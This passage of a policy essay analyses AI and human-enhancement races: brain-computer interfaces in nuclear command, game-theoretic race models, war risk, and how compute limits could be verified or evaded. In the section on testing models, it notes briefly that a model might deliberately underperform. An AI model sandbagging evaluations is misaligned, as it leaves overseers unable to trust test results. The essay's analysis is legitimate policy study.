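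### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface could in principle help adults within months, but there is no good evidence yet that an implant makes a healthy person better at scientific reasoning.

Current devices mostly change how fast information passes between a person and a machine. Suppose a scientist spends one hour of an eight-hour day typing. An implant that doubled her typing speed would save half an hour, or about 6 per cent of the day, but it would not give her better ideas. A link to an AI system might, but she can already consult one through a keyboard, without surgery.

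Davis and colleagues list high-bandwidth implants and direct communication between brains separately from ordinary brain-computer interfaces. These more ambitious devices are the ones that might change how well people think, and the ones a foreign intelligence service would want to watch. Davis and colleagues also report that Russian military scientists describe future soldiers who would control weapons with neural signals.

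### Soldiers and scientists

Enhanced soldiers mainly affect the battles they fight in. Suppose a country with an army of 500,000 makes 1,000 special forces soldiers twice as effective. That might decide a raid, but it adds only about 0.2 per cent to the strength of the whole army. Davis and colleagues imagine Chinese special forces with genes edited for better night vision or endurance. But night-vision goggles already exist, and better endurance would not help to find submarines or intercept missiles.

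A scientist's work can affect a whole country. A researcher who finds a way to track submarines makes every submarine in a rival's fleet more vulnerable, and one who finds a better way to train AI may help every AI project in the country. So a few hundred enhanced scientists could matter more than many thousands of enhanced soldiers. They are also harder to count, since they look like anyone else and may work in civilian universities. But the advantage they provide is in one respect less secure than that of enhanced soldiers, because a rival can steal their discoveries.

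A state that feared enhancement would therefore do better to watch fertility research and the careers of gifted children than military drug trials. Drugs for healthy adults could take effect sooner than any genetic method, but the stimulants that soldiers take mostly help a tired person perform as well as a rested one, and do not turn an average researcher into an outstanding one.

### Enhancement in nuclear command

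The soldiers who watch for nuclear attacks and launch nuclear weapons are an exception, because one soldier's mistake could start a war. Favaro and Schwarz (2022), in *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, imagine brain-computer interfaces at three points in the process. These are thought experiments, and no country is known to use such devices in its nuclear forces.

In the first, a president consults senior advisers about a possible launch. An interface sends data straight to the military officers among them, and an AI system gives the senior commander recommendations in real time. The advisers have more information but no guarantee that it is correct. They may trust the machine too readily, and pressure to act on its advice may cut short the discussion before anyone suggests a way to avoid war.

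The second involves the launch crews. According to Favaro and Schwarz, the United States can already launch a land-based missile within five minutes of a decision, and a submarine-based missile within 15. Crews linked by interfaces could receive the codes, check them and act still faster. But they would have less time to notice a mistake, and an enemy might hack the network.

The third danger is that people might be unable to tell a computer's conclusion from their own. This could have happened to Petrov during the Soviet false alarm of 1983 if the warning had gone directly into his brain and those of his colleagues. It is probably the most serious of the three dangers, because it removes an independent check. Suppose that three officers each have an 80 per cent chance of recognising a false alarm. If they judge separately, the chance that all three are fooled is 0.8 per cent. If an interface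 gives them all the same impression, so that they are right or wrong together, the chance rises to 20 per cent.

Faster communication can give leaders more time to deliberate. If missiles will land in 20 minutes and a launch takes five, a president has 15 minutes to decide. Cutting the launch time to three minutes would give the president two more. But the government might also use the device to speed up the decision, especially if it feared that its missiles would not survive an attack.

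Favaro and Schwarz also see a possible benefit in using sensors to monitor nuclear crews. Their work is isolated and monotonous, and missile crews on long alerts have reported hallucinations, poor balance and slowed movements. Sensors could detect these symptoms early, so that commanders could relieve exhausted people before they made a mistake. Unlike the three scenarios, this requires no link between a brain and the launch system. A wristband that measured sleep might provide much of the benefit, if commanders had enough trained people to replace the tired ones.

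## Does racing make war and accidents more likely?

A race can do harm even if nobody gains a decisive advantage from it. States in a hurry may neglect safety, and a state that falls behind may attack the leader. There are several mathematical models of these dangers, and in most of them rivals take bigger risks the more hostile they are. The models differ on whether it helps to know a rival's progress, and on whether a race is safer when one side is clearly ahead.

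### Trading safety for speed

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong announced a simple model of a risky AI race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set one out in full, with these rules:

- Each of n teams has a capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ. The number µ is the capability spread.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
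- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is enmity. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

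In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams face the same choice, so in equilibrium they choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

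s = µ / (n × e), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

With a spread of 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. With two teams, each would expect a payoff of 0.5 if both took every precaution, but each expects only 0.25 in equilibrium.

Without an agreement, the two teams cannot hold at an intermediate level of safety. If both were at a safety level of 0.6, a team that dropped to 0.59 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.300 to 0.301. Its rival would then do the same. Lower enmity weakens the incentive to cut safety. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams would take every precaution, but five would choose a safety level of 0.4.

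### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated how the chance of disaster changes when teams know more. Their formulas give the following chances for two teams with full enmity.

| Capability spread | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
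| 4 | 0 | 8 per cent | 23 per cent |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability may already be ahead, in which case cutting corners adds danger for no benefit, but a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The follower gets s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where s is the leader's safety level and e is the enmity between the teams, so it will lower its own safety to that level to overtake. The leader stays in front only if its lead covers the difference, s × e, so its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes only 0.3 of the possible precautions.

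The ranking changes when rivals are less hostile. With a spread of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent if capabilities are public and 56 per cent if each team knows only its own.

Luck also affects whether public information makes a race more dangerous. In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let a team with a lower score win sometimes. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only if a lead of 0.1 gives at least about a 65 per cent chance of winning. If luck matters more than that, public information is safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners in a close race, and states that are far apart can see that they need not compete.

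Two of their historical cases support openness. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the American bomb project, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so better information did not end the build-up.

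*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason to favour openness. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, one can build up a lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In the paper's model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each firm can hold back because it expects the other to do the same. In between, either outcome is stable. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by about 20 per cent a year, and that safety research moves half as fast as AI can. Two equally advanced firms at the limit of what is safe would then both do better to keep pace with safety research once racing brought a risk of disaster above about 10 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh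 wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot react to each other afterwards. Openness therefore seems most useful early in a race, when states can still adjust to what they learn, and most dangerous in a final sprint.

### What the 2013 model leaves out

Nobody in the 2013 model can pause, steal, attack or sign an agreement, and only the winner's precautions matter. If both sides run dangerous tests, the loser can cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this makes states less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If both sides' precautions count equally, two fully hostile states with a spread of 1 choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

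In the 2013 model, a disaster is also never worse than a bitter enemy's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops this limit and lets each state choose between pausing and racing, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if a racing state wins. In its example of well-informed enemies, two evenly matched states can agree to pause if each thinks a disaster would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If each thinks it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, either would pause even if its rival raced. Between those values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust.

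A failed human enhancement programme mainly harms the country that ran it, so the 2013 model's assumption of a shared disaster does not fit. We can adapt the model by giving a state 0.5 instead of 0 when its rival wins the race but the rival's programme fails. Two fully hostile states with a spread of 1 would then choose a safety level of 0.67 instead of 0.5. They would still neglect some safety precautions, but fewer, because each would bear the harm from its own failures.

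### Racing in two technologies at once

Klerx (2025) models both technologies together in *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement*, a paper in an Austrian National Defence Academy book on human enhancement. In the model, two powers each divide a budget between AI and enhancement. A power gains α if its AI leads its rival's by more than a set margin, and β if it has a similar lead in enhancement. Its payoff is these gains minus the cost of its programmes and the risks they bring.

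Klerx says that when each side fears the other's advantage, the race has a "prisoner's dilemma" dynamic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Klerx's payoffs do not necessarily produce a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with AI alone, a lead is worth 10 and a programme costs 4. If both powers race equally hard, neither gains a lead. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

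| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | −4, −4 |

If B races, A does better to hold back and save its money. The outcome is therefore stable only when exactly one power races. If they cannot settle which one that will be, each may race 60 per cent of the time, in which case both will race 36 per cent of the time.

The formula leaves out the fear that Klerx mentions, because in it a power loses nothing when its rival pulls ahead. Suppose instead that the power loses 8.

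| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −8, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −8 | −4, −4 |

Racing is now better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, yet both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever the gain from leading and the loss from being overtaken both exceed the loss from racing itself.

The loss from being overtaken also affects which technology a power chooses. Suppose a lead in enhancement is worth 5 and an enhancement programme, like an AI programme, costs 4. If A races in AI and B loses nothing by being overtaken, B does best to specialise in enhancement, where it gains 1. If falling behind in AI instead means a loss of 8, specialising leaves B with −7 and matching A's AI programme leaves it with −4, so B joins the AI race.

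Progress in one technology can speed up the other. Klerx's examples are AI that finds new drugs and enhanced scientists who do better AI research. At present, AI is likely to speed up enhancement much sooner than enhancement speeds up AI. AI might cut the search for useful genes from ten years to two, whereas enhanced people born now could not speed up AI research before the 2050s. If a lead in AI also brought a lead in enhancement, the AI lead would be worth 15 in the example instead of 10, and states would be more tempted to race.

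### Would a race lead to war?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. If both hold, China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and might hope to keep the war limited.

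They consider three ways the United States might escape this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing to build it, and America would have no reason to hurry. America might hide its project, but construction, power use and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win the race itself, in which case the race would have to be very close, and America would have no time to spare for safety.

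China could also keep up by stealing the results, which would make an attack less necessary but leave America gaining little from its effort. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) describes war games in which the theft of models or research secrets was among the most common moves, and the victims often found out only near the end. According to Katzke and Futerman, states that were behind in these games regularly turned to direct military conflict. War games can reveal temptations that planners have missed, but people take risks in a game that they might not take in a real conflict.

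The same assumptions make losing control of AI more dangerous. An AI able to defeat any great power's forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, since rivals would otherwise copy the technology or intervene, and that rapid progress leaves little time to develop methods of control. They also fear for democracy in the winning country, because the few people controlling the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners and could more easily stage a coup.

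This is a good argument against anyone who says that America must race because the winner will dominate the world. It is weaker against those who want a lead in AI for economic reasons. But even if neither country can gain a decisive advantage, racing for one can do damage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks both countries might end up with more powerful weapons and worse relations, in a standoff like the Cold War.

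The historical evidence on arms races and war is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that early studies found wars more common after rapid build-ups. A 1987 study found no such effect for short bursts of arming. A 1997 study found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but not those that involved nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. The nuclear exception is mildly reassuring, because the United States and China are both nuclear powers. However, none of those arms races threatened to make one side's nuclear weapons useless, as a race for superintelligence might. States also arm because they expect a war, so a link between arms races and war does not prove that arming causes wars.

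### Could rivals trust each other to stop?

Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing give states a reason to stop together. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. For example, suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

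That low threshold depends on the numbers. If racing alone were worth 9 and being left behind were worth −20, a state would need to be more than 95 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, America could build superintelligence now with a 10 per cent risk of losing control. If it waits, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds it, which America considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will build it, but would wait if it could be confident that China would stop.

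RAND has published research on both sides. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* states the pessimistic view in its title. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that accounting for risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, could create conditions for cooperation.

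### Can a comfortable leader afford caution?

Supporters of racing reply that a country far enough ahead can slow down for safety and still win. Amodei relies on this when he says that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead.

The 2013 model supports the reply when capabilities are public. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so it takes every precaution once its lead is at least as large as the enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also supports the reply. If a disaster would be 1.5 times as bad as winning would be good, two evenly matched states would both race, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster. But if one state had a lead that would give it an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behaved alike, it would do better to pause even if the other raced. The risk of disaster would then fall to about 6 per cent, and the leader's chance of winning would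 fall to 62 per cent.

A lead of a few months may not allow much caution. If taking every precaution would delay a project by two years, a six-month lead leaves time for a quarter of them. By the 2013 formula, a leader facing full enmity would choose a safety level of 0.25, and one facing half as much enmity would choose 0.5. We should not read 0.25 as a 75 per cent risk of disaster, because the model assumes that a project with no precautions always fails. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model may also go somewhat beyond what is safe before pausing to let safety research or its rival catch up.

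The follower might also become more reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race in which states learn over time and can wait until they understand a technology better. A follower with little hope of winning gives up, and one that is only moderately hostile waits. But a capable and very hostile follower deploys the technology before it is safe, because it has no other way to win. In that case, the danger falls when the follower catches up. China has strong AI companies and is only months behind, so it could be this kind of follower if relations became hostile enough.

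Stafford and colleagues found that better safety research can encourage states to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. For example, a state might refuse to deploy a system with a 50 per cent chance of disaster but accept one with a 30 per cent chance. Research that reduced the risk from 50 to 30 per cent would then make a disaster more likely, although further progress would eventually make everyone safer.

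None of these models of a leader's caution includes the possibility that the follower attacks. Under MAIM, a longer lead would give the follower more reason to strike, because the leader would look more likely to succeed. The leader could reduce this danger by pausing where its rival can see it. A secret pause would give the leader's engineers the same extra time but would not reassure the rival.

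## Can limits on AI development be verified and enforced?

A pause in AI development reassures a rival only if the rival can verify that the work has stopped. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, governments would need to verify where AI chips are, what the chips are computing and what researchers are working on.

Enforcement would naturally start with chips because they are so hard to make. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines they need. Aguirre is optimistic about enforcement because this supply chain is so narrow, and he is probably right about chips that haven't been made yet. But millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

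### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways to track chips. The first needs no new technology. Owners declare their data centres, inspectors count the chips and check their serial numbers, and cameras and guards at the exits make sure that none leave. Inspectors can check a sample instead of every chip. If an operator has secretly removed 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 declared chips, a random check of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But foreign inspectors have to enter the building, and counting cannot reveal undeclared chips.

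In the second method, a server checks a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. The weak point is the secret key stored in the chip to identify it. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device at the declared location and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect their keys from a determined government. It might take one or two years to develop a tamper-proof box for each chip that would destroy the chip if anyone broke in, and another year to produce and install the boxes.

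The Scher draft relies on the first method. Governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips above the limit of 16 H100s and gather them in monitored facilities. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

### What are the chips doing?

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. This is difficult because training a new model and running an existing one use the same basic arithmetic.

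The best check that could be ready soon would limit communication between chips, making it harder to train large models while still allowing finished ones to run. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. A few dozen chips can run a finished model, and they send out little except text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They would need to see the cables and network equipment but not the code. The slow connections might make it impractical to run models that work with images or video, and better methods of training across scattered computers could defeat the check.

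Another check is to repeat part of the work. The operator keeps a detailed record of each training run, and inspectors re-run a few short segments, in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They also add up all the declared work to check that the chips had no time left for anything else. This sum is inexact because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. If inspectors accept this as normal, an operator who avoids the repetition could use the other 5 × 10²⁴ operations for undeclared work, which is five times the draft's cap on a whole training run.

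Governments may also want to test each other's models, for example to confirm that progress has slowed. They would need to know that the tested model was the one in use. A secure part of a chip could compute a fingerprint, a short number derived from the model's files, during the test and again during ordinary use. If the fingerprints match, the models are the same. The test could still mislead, because a developer might train a model to do badly, or the model might deliberately underperform.

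| Check | What it could show | What inspectors need to see | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, counting and cameras | Declared chips are still in place | The inside of data centres | Under 2 years |
| Timed messages | Roughly where each chip is | Nothing on site | 2 to 4 years |
| Switching chips off | No training at all | The power supply | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups | No large training run, with present methods | Cables and network equipment | Under 1 year |
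| Patterns of power use | Chips are doing the same approved work as before | The code, for a short time | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples | Declared work really took place | Code and models, in a trusted data centre | 1 to 5 years |
| A secure monitoring processor beside each chip | Many kinds of forbidden work | The chips, during installation | 2 to 5 years |
| Model fingerprints | The tested model is the one in use | Little besides the fingerprint | 1 to 4 years |

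The time estimates are Scher and Thiergart's, from November 2024, and they assume that somebody does the work. About a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on building monitoring into chips. Inspectors who read all the code need no special hardware, so access can make up for missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to be much more intrusive than one signed after five years of engineering.

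The checks closest to ready are also aimed at training. But chips with connections too slow to train a model could still run many copies of an existing model that does AI research. To prevent this, inspectors would have to keep capable models inside a few guarded data centres and screen what people used them for. Scher and Thiergart think security there would have to be good enough to stop the developer's own staff from taking a copy.

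### How large a project could stay hidden?

Suppose a government keeps 1,000 H100s off the register and trains a model on them in secret. The time it needs is

total operations / (number of chips × effective speed of each chip).

An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's cap. If better algorithms cut the operations needed by two-thirds, the run would take about 96 days.

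| Hidden H100s | Power for the chips | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time if methods are three times better | Could others find them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 days | 1 day | Easily |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 29 days | 10 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 290 days | 96 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.07 megawatts | 8 years | 2.6 years | With difficulty |
| 16 | 0.01 megawatts | 50 years | 17 years | With great difficulty |

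The last column roughly follows Scher and colleagues' judgement. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips and use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect their power lines and waste heat. A data centre with 300,000 H100s needs 210 megawatts for its chips alone, 300 times as much as the hidden project. The hidden project would use about as much power as 1,000 American homes, which could be mistaken for the power use of an ordinary factory.

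Inspectors would therefore have to find the 1,000 chips through sales records, informers or spies. In a country with a million AI chips, they could rule out a project of this size only by accounting for more than 99.9 per cent of those chips. However, 290 days is a minimum, because developers usually need many experiments before a successful run, and a secret team would have trouble hiring people and replacing broken equipment.

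A government with only 100 hidden chips would do best to wait. A training run started now would take eight years. If training methods kept improving threefold each year, a run started two years from now would take less than 11 months. This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that earlier proposals had not established at what size checks become impossible. It separates three tasks: stopping states from escaping the controls, stopping them from acquiring chips outside the controls, and detecting chips they have already hidden. At 1,000 chips detection is doubtful, so most effort should probably go into tracking sales before anyone can hide the chips.

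### Why research is harder to check

Developing a new training method produces almost nothing that a satellite could detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing around half of these innovations took the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips, and the draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 without monitoring.

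A ban on research would still have some use. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster. Scher suggests that inspectors at monitored data centres review every large training run for unfamiliar methods, which might have come from forbidden research. However, the team could avoid inspection by using its discovery on hidden chips of its own.

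Scher lists 28 methods, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and AI systems that read a company's code and report only violations. He has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary espionage for finding secret projects. Governments could offer informers money, and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

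Whistleblowing works best against large, slow projects. If 200 people know about a project and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it within 290 days is about 55 per cent. Better algorithms that shortened the project to 96 days would lower the chance to 23 per cent. If AI also did most of the work, so that only 20 people knew about the project, the chance would fall below 3 per cent.

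Only a few thousand to tens of thousands of people can currently advance frontier AI, so governments could keep track of many of them. Most would also obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the effort put into this research to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold improvement in training methods would take ten to a hundred years instead of one. Automated research could undo much of this slowdown, because criminal penalties don't deter software and anyone who has a capable model can copy it.

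The checks could be oppressive for scientists working legally in nearby fields. Under some of the methods on Scher's list, officials would approve research plans in advance and read results before publication. Software would record what researchers did on their work computers, and some researchers would have to work in secure rooms without phones. The draft treaty also forbids teaching or publishing prohibited research. American law sets a precedent by classifying nuclear weapon designs as secret by default, but AI research has been far more open, and its methods have many harmless uses.

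Screening would also cast suspicion on many innocent people. If officials screened 20,000 researchers, of whom 20 were breaking the rules, a test that caught 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else would flag 18 violators and 999 innocent people. A careful government would treat these results only as a reason to investigate further, but a repressive one could use them against its critics. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He thinks whistleblower schemes carry little risk of this, so they are a better place to start than monitoring software on every researcher's laptop.

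### Can inspectors see enough without seeing too much?

Inspections can also endanger the state that allows them. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing not to arm, but monitoring has to reveal enough to show that each is complying without revealing so much that it threatens their security. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

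Suppose an AI agreement would benefit a government by 20 units before it counts the risks, and undetected cheating by its rival would harm it by 100. Light inspections leave a 30 per cent chance of undetected cheating and do 2 units of harm by revealing secrets. Thorough inspections cut the chance to 5 per cent but do 25 units of harm by revealing secrets. The government expects to lose 12 overall with light inspections and 10 with thorough ones, so it refuses both. If better technology reduced the harm from thorough inspections to 5, the government would expect to gain 10 and could sign.

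The most dangerous secret about mobile missiles and submarines is their location. The largest data centres are already visible from space, so inspectors would add little to an enemy's list of targets. But they might learn how to disrupt the cooling or get past the guards, which would help a saboteur, or they might copy a model's files and training methods. Companies as well as governments would have reason to object. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want arms control to limit a technology's valuable civilian uses.

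Arms controllers faced a similar problem with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI has no comparable measurement to show in advance whether a system is dangerous.

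Narrower questions may be easier to answer without revealing secrets. The data centre that re-runs samples of work could report only whether the results matched. Inspectors who had seen code could live on site and have limited contact with their own governments. Each side would still worry that the other had hidden a way into the monitoring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this with a method for fingerprinting all the data entering and leaving a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors could use these fingerprints to check an operator's account of the work without holding the data themselves.

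The Scher draft would rely less on physical access and more on automated checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. This might persuade more governments to sign, but a military data centre is an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

### What happens when a state breaks the rules?

A state could break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and reconnecting its registered chips. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s would complete 10²⁵ operations in three days, and a million would do it in seven hours, while sanctions usually take months to have a serious effect. The state might have a much better model before other governments had agreed on a response, though it would not have superintelligence within a week, because it would have to restart research that had stopped.

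Governments have shut out inspectors before. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its participation in the transparency arrangements of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, a year after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The treaty expired in February 2026. States can tolerate losing sight of a rival's warheads for a few months when each side is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A similar gap in monitoring AI development would be much less tolerable if the rival might be starting an intelligence explosion.

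A hidden violation may develop more slowly, but other governments have to prove it. Under the Scher draft, an accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation was unconvincing, the treaty's council could order a short-notice inspection, and the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search any vehicles that left. But the council could order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse such inspections, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

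Governments may also fail to act on violations they know about. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that the US government is usually reluctant to challenge violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and continues to comply with terms its opponents have already broken.

Detection without punishment deters very little. Suppose a secret project would benefit a government by 100 units, while timely punishment would stop the project and leave the government 40 units worse off than if it had not cheated. The government would then expect to gain from cheating unless the chance of timely punishment was above 71 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it if timely punishment always followed. If other governments punished only half the cases they detected, the chance of punishment would be 40 per cent, and the government would cheat. Raising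 the penalty to 400 units would lower the threshold to 20 per cent, but only if the penalty was imposed before the state had grown strong enough to ignore it.

Countries that never join would not have inspectors. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making chips, and could also stop renting them computing power. These restrictions might hold back most countries for years, because few can make advanced chips. They would have less effect on a country that already had a large stockpile of chips, and isolation does not always stop a determined government. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite United Nations sanctions.

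Taiwan needs a special arrangement. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, but most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not easily sign a treaty. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for chips.

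The draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, but governments could build a faster and less violent penalty into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would need regular permission from several governments to keep working, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres. Such devices might stop an open breakout before training finished, though they would not affect older chips that a government had hidden. They would also make Coe and Vaynman's dilemma worse, because a government that could shut down a violator's data centres could do the same to a compliant rival at the start of a war. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to use its switch first.

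## Can limits on human enhancement be verified and enforced?

Many governments already ban heritable genome editing, while none has capped the training of AI models. But the editing bans are national laws aimed at doctors and scientists, and no government has agreed to let a rival's inspectors check its compliance. Few of these laws cover embryo selection, the genetic method closest to wide use.

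### The rules in 2026

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of policies in 96 countries, found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. Fewer countries restricted editing embryos for research. Of the 96, 23 banned it, 11 expressly allowed it and most had no specific policy, so scientists can develop the technique in some countries that prohibit its use in pregnancy.

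| | Heritable genome editing | Choosing embryos for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The drug regulator may not consider applications for trials | Legal; companies sell predictions |
| China | A crime since 2021, with up to seven years in prison | Outside the 2021 offence |
| Japan | A crime from July 2027, with up to ten years in prison | Outside the new law |
| Britain | Doctors may not transfer edited embryos to a woman | Clinics may test only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved |

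The American ban works indirectly. According to the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025), no explicit federal law forbids research on editing embryos, but the Food and Drug Administration cannot consider trials that would create embryos with heritable changes. Congress imposes that restriction through the annual budget, so it would lapse if left out of one year's budget. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics, the New York company working on individual disease genes, hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

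Countries differ much more in their rules on embryo selection, according to Medical Xpress' *Global review finds wide gaps in rules for polygenic embryo testing* (2026). Even a strict national rule is easy to get round, because a clinic that tests embryos for disease may produce the genetic data that a company abroad would need to rank them by predicted IQ.

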